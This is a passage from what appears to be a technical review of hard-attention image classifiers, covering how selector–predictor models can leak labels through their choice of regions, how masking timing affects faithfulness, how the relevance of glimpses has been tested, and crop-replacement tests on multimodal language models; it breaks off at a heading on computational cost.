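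Jethani and colleagues then used 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. L2X selected ten small squares per image and classified 75.0% of the test images correctly, but its accuracy under EVAL-X was only 54.0%, little better than chance. INVASE and BASE-X did slightly worse under EVAL-X, and REAL-X did best. Two radiologists ranked the four methods on 50 of the X-rays by whether the selected squares were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, and L2X came last with 3.57. The radiologists' ranking measures plausibility, but it put REAL-X first, as EVAL-X did.

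EVAL-X must handle every possible subset of the input, which is difficult for images. If each of 784 pixels is kept with probability one half, a training image has about 392 visible pixels and almost never fewer than 340. The evaluator will practically never train on an image with one visible pixel, so its score for L2X depends partly on extrapolation. On the 11-input datasets, Jethani and colleagues could check the method by training a separate model for each of the 2,048 possible subsets. EVAL-X gave slightly lower scores than those models, but REAL-X ranked first under both evaluations.

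A similar test for glimpse models would be to train a second predictor on randomly placed glimpses, then give it the glimpses that the selector chose. If it were much less accurate than the original predictor, that would suggest that the original relied on something other than the glimpses' content.

### Why random subsets do not remove all leakage

The film-review strategy of Hsia and colleagues shows a gap in this test. It gets an EVAL-X score of 83.7%, close enough to the classifier's own accuracy that the test would not flag the selection. EVAL-X detects codes that only a specially trained predictor can decode. It misses this strategy because the selected words are typical of the predicted label, so any competent classifier will predict that label from them.

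A small example from Oosterhuis and colleagues helps explain why REAL-X has the same gap. There are two inputs, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label is their sum. Without hidden information, a predictor must see both inputs to always get the sum right. The third column gives their example of a code, and the last column applies the same idea to a predictor trained on random subsets, as in REAL-X.

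| Inputs | Sum | Displayed, with a code | Displayed, without a code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | First input, 1 | Both |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | Second input, 1 | Neither |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | Second input, 0 | Neither |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | Neither | Both |

In the third column, each display belongs to only one sum, so a predictor that has learned the list is always right. In the last column, the predictor has no list, so when neither input is displayed it predicts 1, the most common sum. The selector hides both inputs exactly when the sum is 1. The predictions are again perfect with half of the inputs hidden, and the explanation wrongly suggests that neither input mattered when the sum was 1.

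Oosterhuis and colleagues found leakage of some kind in every existing method they tested. They used ten inputs and a known formula for the label, so they could calculate the best accuracy possible without leakage. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet all exceeded that limit. TabNet predicted the label perfectly from two inputs, although the formula uses all ten.

Puli and colleagues reached a similar verdict on REAL-X using pictures of cats and dogs. When they restricted it to one of the four patches, it showed the relevant animal and omitted the colour on every image. A one-patch budget leaves no room for both, so the omission is partly due to the budget. Jethani and colleagues had earlier let REAL-X choose how many inputs to show, and it included the steering input. Most glimpse models, however, have a fixed budget.

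Puli and colleagues also show that, under such a budget, EVAL-X can rank a misleading selection above one that is not misleading. Showing the animal without the colour scored −0.41, while a fixed rule that always shows the lower-right patch scored −0.61. Scores closer to zero are better, and guessing scores −0.69. The fixed rule is not very informative, but its choice of patch cannot encode anything because it never varies. Their own measure, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for any information that the choice of patch adds to what the patch shows. It lowers the misleading selection's score to −0.87 and leaves the fixed rule's at −0.61.

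### Designs that prevent leakage

Oosterhuis and colleagues designed SUWR to meet their own condition. It selects inputs in several rounds, using only the values it has already selected, and it can never undo a selection. Its first choice has to be blind because it hasn't seen any values yet. They argue that this drawback is unavoidable when selecting without leakage. RAM has the same drawback because its first glimpse is random.

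On pictures of clothing only 28 pixels across, SUWR selected patches of 3 by 3 pixels. With six patches, it was more accurate than a method that uses the same ten patches for every image, and REAL-X did worse than both. SUWR classified one pair of trousers from two patches, and a bag from three patches on its edges and one empty patch. Some of these explanations look odd, but the predictor had no other information about the image. Oosterhuis and colleagues leave larger images to future work.

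Designers of image classifiers still train selectors and predictors together. Vandenhirtz and Vogt (2025), in *From Pixels to Perception*, describe a classifier called P2P that selects irregular regions matching the visible parts of an object and blacks out the rest of the image. They chose regions because a selector that picks single pixels can hide 80% of an image behind an evenly spaced mask with almost no loss of accuracy, and such a mask doesn't explain the prediction. Whole regions are easier for people to interpret, but the predictor can still use the shape of the black areas. Vandenhirtz and Vogt check faithfulness by adding or removing selected pixels and observing how the prediction changes. These edits would also disturb a code if the predictor had learned one, so a change in the prediction doesn't show whether the predictor relied on a code or on real evidence.

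Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, try to make the blanks unreadable. In one of their examples, the temperature determines which drinks affect a café's profit. If a blank temperature always appears as 0, the selector can blank it on warm days only, and the predictor learns that 0 means warm. Hide&Seek replaces missing values with random draws from the data, so a hidden temperature looks like any other temperature. For each input it computes

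z = m · x + (1 − m) · x̂

where x is the true value, x̂ is the random draw, and m is a number between 0 and 1 that the selector sets. Because m can vary smoothly, backpropagation can train both parts together without REINFORCE.

Contrary to Oosterhuis and Puli, Ellinson and colleagues describe REAL-X as free of leakage. They use "leakage" to mean that the predictor learns to infer the class from which inputs are blanked out, and REAL-X prevents this. The other two groups also count leakage through the choice of visible values, which can occur even when the predictor ignores the pattern of blanks. In their experiments, Ellinson and colleagues found no leakage from Hide&Seek, even when the inputs were strongly correlated.

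Photographs would be a harder test for Hide&Seek because it draws each replacement value separately. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, so a region filled this way would look like static and the predictor could easily recognise it. The smooth mask also shares a weakness of soft attention, because an input with m = 0.1 still contributes a tenth of its true value.

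## Whether information from outside the glimpses reaches the prediction

The argument that hard attention is interpretable by design assumes that the predictor receives no information from outside the selected regions, so that anyone who sees those regions sees all the evidence behind the prediction. Many hard-attention models, including some of the newest, do not meet this condition.

Pixels outside the displayed regions can affect the prediction in three ways. The model may use a coarse view of the whole image in its decision. The features of a selected region may have receptive fields that extend past the region's edges. Or the model may give unselected regions small weights instead of removing them. Even if a model avoids all three, its selector might encode the label in its choice of regions.

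### Three ways past the glimpses

Information from outside the glimpses most often reaches the prediction through a coarse view of the whole image. TNet averages features from this view into its decision, and AdaptiveNN builds its internal representation on such features. Hassler and colleagues note that models which crop rectangles from an image typically start with the whole image at low resolution, citing five examples from 2020 to 2026. One of these, AdaGlimpse, can set both the size and location of each crop, and it learned to begin with an overview without being built to do so.

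Ba and colleagues kept the coarse view from DRAM's classifier because they saw it as a "short cut", easier to learn from than a combination of several glimpses. The coarse view still improved accuracy when DRAM used it only to choose where to glimpse. On images containing two handwritten digits among distracting fragments, DRAM misclassified 5% of the pairs with the coarse view and 7% without it.

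A glimpse can also include a coarse view of its surroundings. DRAM can pair each sharp crop with a blurred, wider one, as RAM did for cluttered images. EVA does this at every step, and the wider view reaches its classifier through the lower level of its memory. Pan and colleagues accurately describe EVA as using only the glimpsed patches "as high-resolution input", but their example of a scanpath on a larger photograph outlines only the sharp crops, so a user who saw only those outlines would miss part of the classifier's input. In their work on centre bias, Pan and colleagues expected that too broad a view would let a model recognise the image passively, with little need to explore it.

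In FoAViS, every glimpse covers the whole image. The model samples 64 points on each of 64 rings around the fixation, and the outermost ring's radius equals the width of the image. Neighbouring points are about 1 pixel apart on a ring with a radius of 10 pixels, and about 10 pixels apart on a ring with a radius of 100. Hassler and colleagues built FoAViS to study gaze, where blurred peripheral vision is an advantage. But a list of its fixations only shows where the model sampled most densely, and can't be used to identify which pixels it left out.

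When a model computes features first and then selects among them, the receptive field determines how much of the image a selected feature can depend on. The hard version of the 2015 captioning network works this way, so the one feature vector it selects may depend on much of the photograph. Saccader also selects among computed features, but Elsayed and colleagues limited the receptive field of each one to 77 by 77 pixels. Pan and colleagues compared EVA with a version of Saccader that used an ordinary ResNet, which doesn't have that limit. AdaptiveNN crops the image first, but a crop's features can still depend on pixels outside it through the internal representation.

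Soft weights let information through because the usual formula, the softmax, never gives exactly zero. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. Suppose an image has 196 tokens, and one of them, on a bird's beak, scores 5 points higher than all the others, which are tied. Its weight is about 148 times that of any other token, and a heatmap would show a single bright square. Yet the beak token has only 43% of the total weight. The other 195 tokens have about 0.3% each, which adds up to 57%.

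The table shows which models let information in by each route. It includes PDiscoFormer, the part-finding network on which iFAM builds.

| Model | Coarse view in the decision | Features extend past the selected region | Soft weights on unselected regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAM, single small crop | No | No | No |
| RAM with wider crops, EVA | Yes, around each glimpse | No | No |
| DRAM | Only around each glimpse | No | No |
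| Captioning network, hard version | No | Yes | No |
| Saccader | No | No | No |
| TNet | Yes | No | No |
| AdaptiveNN | Yes | Yes | No |
| PDiscoFormer | No | Yes | Yes |
| iFAM | No | No | No |

A "yes" in the first column is easier to remedy than one in the others, because a display can include the coarse view next to the glimpses. This makes the explanation complete but less informative, since it no longer rules out any large part of the image.

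### How much TNet's coarse view contributes

TNet can classify an image from the coarse view, from the glimpses, or from both, so its results show how much each contributes. On ImageNet, Papadopoulos and colleagues measured a top-1 accuracy of 67.29% from the coarse view alone. They then left the coarse view out of the average and classified from the glimpses:

| Number of glimpses | Glimpses alone (%) | Glimpses and coarse view (%) | Difference |
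|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67.95 | 74.12 | 6.17 |
| 3 | 69.66 | 74.41 | 4.75 |
| 5 | 71.05 | 74.62 | 3.57 |

The low-resolution image and the glimpses each achieve at least nine tenths of their combined accuracy when used alone. Photographs contain redundant evidence. A tiny picture of a dog on a lawn still shows the dog's shape and colouring, while two close-ups show its fur and face, and either may be enough to identify the breed.

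The accuracies put a lower limit on this overlap. With two glimpses, the two sources are right on 67.29% and 67.95% of images. These add up to 135.24%, so both must be right on at least 35.24% of images. The true share is probably much higher. On these images, the glimpses and the coarse view each contain enough evidence for the answer. A display of the glimpses cannot show whether the model would have answered differently if their content had been different.

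On other images, the displayed glimpses leave out information that the model needs to answer correctly. Adding the coarse view to two glimpses raises accuracy by 6.17 points, so on at least one image in 16 the model is right with the coarse view and wrong without it. With five glimpses, the minimum falls to one image in 28. This drop fits the way TNet averages its feature vectors, since the coarse view is one of three vectors with two glimpses but one of six with five.

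Papadopoulos and colleagues nevertheless read these results as support for TNet's interpretability. They wanted to know whether the glimpses had any value of their own. If the coarse view had done all the classifying, accuracy from the glimpses alone would have been close to zero. Instead it was about the same as that of Saccader, which has no coarse view and scored 67.8% with two glimpses and 69.51% with four. They conclude that the attention policy "can be valuable for interpreting predictions".

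That conclusion is reasonable but weaker than the claim for Saccader. The test shows that TNet's glimpses usually contain enough evidence for the right answer, but a particular answer may also depend on evidence outside them. TNet could make the same comparison for each image it classifies. It has already computed all the feature vectors, so it would only need to average them again without the coarse view and warn the user if the predicted class changed.

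This test removed the coarse view from the predictor, but TNet had still used that view to choose the glimpses, so they were not entirely independent of it here either.

Leaving out a source after training can also make it seem more or less important than it is. On satellite photographs, TNet's accuracy was 47.79% from the coarse view alone and 71.46% with two glimpses. This gap overstates the glimpses' importance, because an ordinary network of the same type reached 62.8% when trained on the same small images. The coarse view therefore held far more information than TNet could use without the glimpses. Papadopoulos and colleagues suspect that the coarse-view features had adapted during training to work in combination with the glimpse features.

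Papadopoulos reports a similar pattern for the same satellite model on a different set of images. TNet's error was 49.94% with the coarse view alone and 29.48% with one glimpse, so the first glimpse seemed to remove more than 20 points of error. But the ordinary network's error from the small image was 36.41%, only about seven points worse than TNet with one glimpse.

### Masking before or after computing features

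A designer can avoid these uncertainties by making sure that the predictor never receives the rest of the image. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025), in *Inherently Faithful Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, a version of their paper on iFAM, distinguish late masking from early masking. Both use a mask s, in which sᵢ is 1 if the model keeps token i and 0 if it does not. Late masking computes features from the whole image x and then averages those of the selected tokens:

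z = (1/N) · Σ sᵢ hᵢ, where h = f(x)

Here f is the network that computes the features, N is the number of tokens, and z is the vector used for classification. Early masking applies the mask m to the input before computing any features:

z = f(m(x, s))

In a photograph of a gull on a lake, late masking removes the lake's features only after the network's layers have mixed information between tokens, so the wing's features may still contain information about the water. With early masking, the network never processes the lake.

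iFAM does this in two stages. In the first, PDiscoFormer divides the image into a set number of foreground parts and a background, learning from class labels and from general assumptions about the shapes of parts. Its weights are close to 0 or 1 but not exactly so, and iFAM rounds them and merges the foreground parts into one mask. Rounding would normally block backpropagation. During training, iFAM therefore uses the rounded mask to make the prediction and the smooth weights to compute the gradients, which lets it train both stages together without REINFORCE.

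The second stage is another transformer, which classifies the image from the selected tokens. Every layer computes

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√D + M) V

Q, K and V are three sets of vectors computed from the tokens. QKᵀ contains a score for each pair of tokens, D is the length of the vectors in Q and K, and V holds the information that passes between tokens. M encodes the mask, with Mᵢⱼ equal to minus infinity if either token i or token j is unselected, and 0 otherwise.

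Suppose a token on the wing has attention scores of 2 for itself, 1 for the beak and 0 for the lake. Without M, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With M, the lake's score becomes minus infinity and its weight zero, so the weights for the wing and the beak rise to 0.73 and 0.27. Because M is applied in every layer, the lake also cannot affect the wing indirectly through a third token.

iFAM therefore gives the guarantee that the by-design argument needs, though for the parts of an object and not for small glimpses. Its first stage still processes the entire image, so the choice of regions remains as hard to interpret as Saccader's.

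### What early masking changes

The Waterbirds test shows how much the order matters. The model must tell waterbirds from landbirds in images that place photographed birds on new backgrounds. In training, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, so a model can do well by classifying the background. Worst-group accuracy exposes this because it measures accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background, such as waterbirds on land.

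| Model | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Early mask, true outline of the bird | 99.2 | 97.2 |
| Late mask, true outline of the bird | 95.7 | 84.0 |
| Early mask, outline from an object detector | 98.6 | 95.2 |
| Late mask, outline from an object detector | 95.3 | 83.3 |
| iFAM, eight parts | 99.0 | 97.0 |
| No mask, fully retrained | 98.6 | 95.8 |

With true outlines, early masking raises worst-group accuracy by 13.2 points over late masking. Using true outlines instead of the detector's adds only 2 points with early masking and 0.7 with late masking, so the timing of the mask matters much more than its accuracy. iFAM comes within 0.2 points of the best result without being given any outlines.

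However, the model with no mask did nearly as well as iFAM and much better than either late-masked model. All of these models use DINOv2, a transformer pretrained on unlabelled photographs, and retraining all of it on Waterbirds was enough to reach 95.8%. The late-masked models may have scored badly partly because of how much of the network was retrained, so the mask may not account for all of the 13.2-point difference.

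The test with 200 bird species gives clearer evidence because Aniraj and colleagues report results for a frozen DINOv2, whose pretrained weights stay fixed. On misleading backgrounds, the frozen network scored 76.6% both without a mask and with a late mask, and 86.9% with an early mask. The late mask gave no protection even though it followed outlines from a network trained to find birds. Retraining the unmasked network raised its accuracy on ordinary photographs but lowered it to 68.4% on misleading backgrounds.

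ImageNet-9 tests the same weakness in models trained on all of ImageNet. It places objects from nine broad categories on backgrounds from either the same category or a random one. The drop in accuracy from the first set to the second shows how much a model depends on backgrounds. DINOv2 without a mask dropped 6.0 points, from 93.1% to 87.1%, while iFAM dropped 2.4 points. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, iFAM scored 84.3% and the unmasked network 84.6%, so ignoring the background barely reduced accuracy.

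Part of iFAM's improvement on ImageNet-9 comes from comparing it with DINOv2, which is unusually sensitive to backgrounds. A transformer of the same size trained only on ImageNet had a gap of 4.6 points, and a larger one had a gap of 3.6. iFAM still did better than both.

### When the mask keeps the wrong things

The guarantee covers only what the mask excludes. A mask that kept the entire image would satisfy it, so a model can use only the regions its mask keeps and still rely on the background. When Aniraj and colleagues used a single foreground part and dropped the assumptions about part shapes, accuracy on the 200 species with misleading backgrounds fell to 80.2%, from 86.1% with the standard four-part version. The excluded regions still could not affect the prediction, but the mask was worse.

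Using more parts can also expose the predictor to more of the background. On the photographs of cats and dogs, iFAM's worst-group accuracy was 88.6% with four parts but 78.8% with eight, including the one that captured indoor furnishings. A user who finds such a part by inspecting a few images can remove it from all predictions. Because of early masking, the predictor then receives nothing from that part.

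Aniraj and colleagues also tested a way to remove individual tokens. iFAM learns a typical feature vector for each part during training. If a token in a new image is further from that vector than 99% of the part's training tokens were, the model moves it to the background. This can remove a branch that the model has mistaken for part of a bird. On cats and dogs, adding this step after removing the furnishings raised worst-group accuracy from 81.7% to 83.0%. It added nothing for PDiscoFormer, which masks late. Even after correction, the eight-part iFAM did worse than the uncorrected four-part version.

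The researchers identified the part to remove by leaving out each part in turn and measuring worst-group accuracy. This requires images labelled with both the animal and the background. A user without such labels would have to judge the parts by eye, which is easier when the unwanted part is easy to recognise, such as a sofa.

Chest X-rays are a more practical case. Patients with a collapsed lung often have a drainage tube in their chest, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the condition. Aniraj and colleagues measured how often a model ranks an X-ray showing a collapsed lung above one that does not, where guessing would score 50%. A retrained medical transformer without a mask scored 92.6% overall but only 54.3% on a subset chosen to exclude the tubes. iFAM scored 92.1% overall and 65.9% on the subset.

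One of iFAM's parts mostly covered the centre of the chest, where collapsed lungs rarely appear but tubes often do. Removing that part, along with unusual tokens from the others, raised the score on the subset without tubes to 69.0%, close to the 72.0% of a model trained with boxes drawn around the disease. The overall score fell to 91.1%, which would be expected if the model had been using the tubes to classify patients who had them.

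## How the relevance of the chosen regions has been tested

Even if a prediction depends only on a model's glimpses, the choice of those glimpses may not matter much. Photographs contain redundant evidence, so six random patches of a dog might lead to the same prediction as the six that the selector picked. Displaying the chosen patches would then faithfully show what the model used, but not that those patches were more useful than others.

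Researchers who call the chosen regions relevant can mean several things. The regions are sufficient if the model gives the same answer from them alone, and necessary if the answer changes without them. The policy is sensitive to content if it would have chosen different regions for a different image. Any of these properties can hold without the others. If two close-ups of a dog's face are each sufficient, neither is necessary. A policy that crops the centre of every picture may supply crops that are both sufficient and necessary while ignoring the picture's content.

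Saccader's patches are sufficient for its prediction because its predictor receives nothing else. Only an experiment can show whether they are also necessary and whether the selector's choice was well founded.

### Covering up Saccader's patches

Elsayed and colleagues hid the patches that Saccader had chosen by setting their pixels to zero, then had a network classify the rest of each image. They did the same with areas chosen by other policies. Hiding Saccader's patches lowered accuracy the most, which they took to confirm that the patches were highly relevant to classification.

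A separate ResNet-v2-50, rather than Saccader, classified the damaged images. It had no part in choosing the patches. The result therefore shows that the patches contain information useful to an ordinary classifier, but not that Saccader's own answers depended on that information. If Saccader had chosen a patch containing a dog's ear but responded mainly to the grass behind it, hiding the patch could still have lowered the ResNet's accuracy, because the ResNet might have used the ear.

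Running Saccader itself on the damaged images would not settle the matter either, since it would choose new patches from whatever remained. A correct answer would show only that the image contained other sufficient evidence. A more direct test would keep the chosen locations and leave one patch at a time out of the average. In the earlier example, three patches had "husky" scores of 6, 2 and 1, and "wolf" scores of 4, 3 and 3.5:

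| Patches in the average | "Husky" | "Wolf" | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 3.0 | 3.5 | Wolf |
| Without the first | 1.5 | 3.25 | Wolf |
| Without the second | 3.5 | 3.75 | Wolf |
| Without the third | 4.0 | 3.5 | Husky |

Only the third patch was necessary for the answer "wolf". The first patch has the highest "wolf" score, but removing it increases the lead of "wolf" over "husky", because the patch's "husky" score is even higher. The test needs almost no extra computation, because Saccader has already scored every patch.

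Setting pixels to zero also makes images unlike those a network normally trains on, so some of the lost accuracy may come from the blank squares and not from the missing content. Hooker and colleagues retrained their networks on damaged images for this reason. Comparing several policies helps, since all of them leave blank areas, but overlapping patches leave one large hole while scattered patches leave many small ones, and these may affect accuracy differently.

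Elsayed and colleagues also checked whether Saccader was more accurate only because its glimpses covered more of the image. They plotted accuracy against the fraction of the image covered. At equal coverage, Saccader's glimpses gave higher accuracy than random patches or patches taken in order of their class scores.

Unlike the occlusion test, that comparison uses Saccader's own predictor, but not for every policy. The random and score-ordered policies used the BagNet trained on all 361 patches of each image. Saccader's version was trained further on the patches its selector picked, so some of Saccader's lead may come from this extra training and not from better locations.

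### When random glimpses win

A difference between classifiers can also make a learned policy seem worse than it is. *Probabilistic Hard Attention Model For Sequentially Observed Scenes* (Rangrej and Clark, 2021) compared several models that never receive the whole image, even as a thumbnail. They included RAM; RAM+, which had the same structure but was trained to give the right answer after every glimpse instead of only after the last; and a model that took its glimpses at random locations.

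The tests used SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and four collections of small photographs of objects and animals. Each glimpse covered 6.25% of the image. The models took seven glimpses per image, so they processed at most 43.75% of it, and less when glimpses overlapped.

On house numbers, RAM+ was the most accurate of the three models, and RAM overtook the random model after the first few glimpses. On the other four datasets, the random model was more accurate than both RAM and RAM+.

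Rangrej and Clark suspected that the random model had an unfair advantage as a classifier. RAM has to use its memory both to classify the image and to choose the next location. The random model doesn't choose locations, so training can devote its whole memory to classification. It could therefore classify images more accurately than RAM even if its glimpses were less informative.

To separate the effect of the chosen regions from that of the classifier, they evaluated every policy with the same ordinary convolutional network, trained on complete images. For each policy, they blanked out everything except its glimpses and gave the masked image to this network. Any difference in accuracy between policies therefore could not come from a difference between classifiers.

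RAM+ beat RAM in this test on every collection, and both beat random glimpses on house numbers. But random glimpses beat both on the photographs of objects and animals. The shared memory therefore cannot fully explain RAM's poor results there, because the locations RAM chose were less informative than random ones, at least to the common network. Rangrej and Clark point out that many of these photographs contain several objects or a repeated pattern, such as a spider's web, so a random glimpse has a good chance of landing on something useful.

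Their own model was the most accurate in both comparisons. When each model used its own classifier, theirs led the best alternative after two glimpses by about 10 percentage points on house numbers, 5 to 6 on CIFAR-10 and the similar CINIC-10, and 2 to 3 on two collections with more classes. The lead shrank as the models took more glimpses. After seven glimpses, their model classified about 8 in 10 CIFAR-10 images correctly, while the ordinary network classified about 9 in 10 correctly from the complete images. Their model also had the highest accuracy for any given area observed, a comparison that Elsayed and colleagues also made.

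Like EVAL-X, a common network has the advantage that it cannot have learned a private code from any of the selectors. But EVAL-X learns from random subsets of the input, whereas this network learned only from complete images and was then tested on images that were more than half blank, so its accuracy partly reflects how well it copes with blank areas. Like the ResNet test of Saccader's patches, this test also measures whether the glimpses are informative in general, not which of them RAM relied on.

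### A standard for where to look

Outperforming random glimpses is a weak test. Harvey and colleagues proposed a much stricter one, based on the statistical theory of experimental design. They treat each glimpse as an experiment and look for the location that would, on average, leave the least uncertainty about the class.

They measure uncertainty by entropy, −Σ p log p, where the sum runs over the classes and p is the probability of each. With logarithms to base 2, entropy is zero when one class is certain and 1 bit when two classes are equally likely. The quantity to minimise is the expected posterior entropy (EPE):

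EPE(lₜ) = E[ H( p(θ | y₁ … yₜ, l₁ … lₜ) ) ]

Here θ is the class, l₁ to lₜ are the glimpse locations, y₁ to yₜ are the pixels at those locations, and H is the entropy. The model has not yet taken glimpse t, so yₜ is unknown. The expectation E averages over its possible values, given the pixels from the earlier glimpses.

Suppose a bird belongs to one of two equally likely species, and the model can look at its beak, its wing or the sky behind it:

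| Next glimpse | What it would reveal | Expected entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Beak | Always makes one species 90% likely | 0.47 |
| Wing | Settles the species half the time, otherwise reveals nothing | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 |
| Sky | Nothing | 1.00 |

The beak is the best choice by a small margin, even though looking at it can never determine the class and looking at the wing might. Under the standard, whether a choice is right therefore depends on the information available to the model beforehand, so a glimpse may be the right choice even if it turns out to be useless.

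Nobody can compute the expectation exactly, because it requires the probability of every possible image. Harvey and colleagues approximate it in three steps:

1. They search a database of 1.5 million computer-generated pictures for ones that match the glimpses taken so far. These stand in for what the rest of the image might contain.
2. For every allowed location, they crop each matching picture there. A convolutional network estimates the class probabilities from the earlier glimpses plus the new crop, and they average the resulting entropies.
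3. They choose the location with the lowest average, take the real glimpse there, and start again.

Harvey and colleagues trained the network in the second step on glimpses at random locations, with an extra input marking which pixels were visible. It therefore resembles the second predictor required to test a glimpse model with EVAL-X, although they built it for another purpose.

The procedure is far too slow for everyday use. For pictures of faces, producing 600 glimpse sequences for one yes-or-no attribute took about ten days on one graphics processor, and there were 40 attributes. Harvey and colleagues instead used the sequences as examples to train a faster selector. With these examples, a RAM-type model needed an average of 3,500 training steps per attribute instead of 24,000, and its glimpses settled on the salient parts of the face.

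Yet this help raised the model's average accuracy only from 86.7% to 87.1%. Without it, the model spread its later glimpses almost evenly over the picture and still did nearly as well as with a sensible policy. Some facial attributes, such as baldness, are uncommon, so a model can often be right about them with little evidence. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a policy has learned where to look.

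Harvey and colleagues ran another comparison on 200 species of birds, this time including sequences designed by hand. These went to the beak, eye, forehead, belly and feet, in that order, with another visible part replacing any that was hidden. A selector trained with the help of the hand-made sequences reached 52.0% accuracy, against 55.4% with the calculated ones, so regions that seem sensible to a person were less useful to the model than regions chosen to reduce its uncertainty. But a model trained with REINFORCE alone, after some special preparation, eventually reached 56.3%. Harvey and colleagues suggest that errors in their approximations may have made the calculated sequences less useful.

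The sequences, which the paper calls "near-optimal", fall short of optimal partly because of the approximations and partly because the method considers one glimpse at a time. It therefore gives no credit to a glimpse that is uninformative in itself but would show the model where to look next. The best location also depends on the network that estimates the probabilities, since a patch of feathers might be enough for one network to identify the species but be of no use to another.

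Rangrej and Clark's model uses the same principle to choose its glimpses while it classifies. It picks the location with the largest expected information gain, which is the current entropy minus the expected posterior entropy, so in theory both methods rank locations identically. Instead of searching a database, the model predicts the features of the regions it has not yet processed. It makes 20 predictions at each step because a few glimpses are usually compatible with many different pictures.

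Unlike RAM's selector, this method gives the user a map of how much information the model predicted each location would provide. In one example, the model misclassified a car as other kinds of vehicle until it had glimpsed a headlight and a mirror. In another, the map faded as the model settled on "bird". The map explains why the model chose one location over another, but the explanation is only as good as the model's predictions about what it has not seen.

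### A policy that always looks at the centre

TNet tended to crop the centre of satellite photographs, which shows how a policy can succeed without responding to the image. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that an ordinary network was about seven points more accurate when given only the object of interest, cropped using marked boxes, than when given the whole scene shrunk to the same size. A close view of the object clearly helps, and because the object is nearly always in the middle, a crop at one fixed location provides that view. With two crops and no marked boxes, TNet was 1.6 points more accurate than an ordinary network that processed the entire scene at the resolution of those crops.

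Masking tests would probably approve of this policy. Covering the centre of a satellite photograph would hide the object and lower any classifier's accuracy, and the centre alone would often be enough to recognise it. Only a comparison across images reveals the problem. One way to make that comparison is to calculate how much a policy's choice of location depends on the image:

I = H(l) − H(l | image)

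The difference H(l) − H(l | image) measures how much the chosen locations depend on the image. H(l) is the entropy of the locations over the whole collection, and H(l | image) is their average entropy for a given image. TNet chooses among nine candidate regions at each level. A deterministic policy that picked the central region for 90% of images and divided the rest equally among the other eight would score 0.77 bits out of a possible 3.17. A policy that always picks the centre scores zero. A random policy also scores zero, because its locations vary just as much when the image stays the same.

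A high score would still not prove that the policy responds to features relevant to the class. A selector that always chose the brightest spot would respond strongly to the image, but its choices would have little to do with the class. Comparing the chosen regions with random or fixed locations as well would help to rule this out.

Papadopoulos and colleagues call TNet's policy on ImageNet highly dependent on content, but their evidence is that its crops look sensible. Judging crops this way is risky. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that many influential methods for interpreting AI models can give plausible-looking results that do not hold up, and cites the heatmap tests of Adebayo and colleagues among its evidence. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study that found apparent brain activity in a dead fish because the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons.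 The equivalent precaution for glimpses is to check how often a fixed or random policy would also land on something meaningful, as most policies would in a photograph with a large dog in the middle.

### Replacing the crop

Some recent multimodal language models, which process both images and text, can crop and enlarge part of an image before answering a question about it. A user who sees the crop will naturally assume that the answer is based on it. Researchers can test this assumption by giving the model a different crop from the one it selected.

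In an early version of this test, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025, *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*) replaced the crops with regions from the wrong part of the picture but kept the model's written reasoning the same. On questions about small details in large photographs, the accuracy of two models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, fell by only 1.05 and 1.64 points, and neither drop was statistically significant. Inserting mistakes into the written reasoning lowered accuracy by 13.09 and 8.20 points. The test had a weakness, however, because reasoning written after the original crop may already have described what was in it, so the model could have read the answer there.

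Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, avoided this problem by replacing the crops while the models were still working. Each time a model asked for a crop, it received one of the same shape from a random place in the same picture, and it wrote the rest of its reasoning with that crop in view. They tested six models on five sets of questions. These are the results on V*, the same set of questions about small details:

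| Model | No cropping (%) | Requested crops (%) | Random crops (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 |

The content of the crops made practically no difference to DeepEyes's accuracy. Mini-o3's fall of 64 points overstates how much its crops contribute, since the model scored 82.3% with no crops at all. The last three models often detected that a crop did not match their request and made new requests until they reached the limit, which Mini-o3 did in 84.8% of its attempts. When Wang, Peng and colleagues forced the models to answer at that point, accuracy only partly recovered. The remaining loss may be due to the lack of useful evidence or to other effects of the wrong crops.

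They therefore also replaced one crop at a time. They kept everything up to and including the request the same, then compared the model's state after the real crop with its state after a random one. Their measure is the margin g, the probability of the correct option minus that of the strongest wrong option:

effect of the crop's content = g(real crop) − g(random crop)

With DeepEyes, a real crop raised the margin by an average of 0.412 and a random crop raised it by 0.359, so most of the increase came from requesting and receiving any crop, and only 0.053 came from the crop's content. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the increases were 0.200 and 0.001, so nearly all of the increase came from the content. Even so, the content changed the margin by less than 0.01 in 56% of Qwen3-VL-8B's requests, compared with 81% for DeepEyes and 29% for Mini-o3. Qwen3-VL-8B's confidence in the answer was often already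 close to 100% before it requested a crop.

All six models receive the whole image before cropping it, so they can answer without using the crops. A classifier such as Saccader has no other evidence, so its predictions must depend on its crops. TNet and AdaptiveNN are closer to the multimodal models, since a coarse view of the whole image contributes to their predictions. Replacing one of their crops with another part of the same image, while keeping the recorded location unchanged, would show how often the predicted class depends on the crop's content.

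## What hard attention costs in computation

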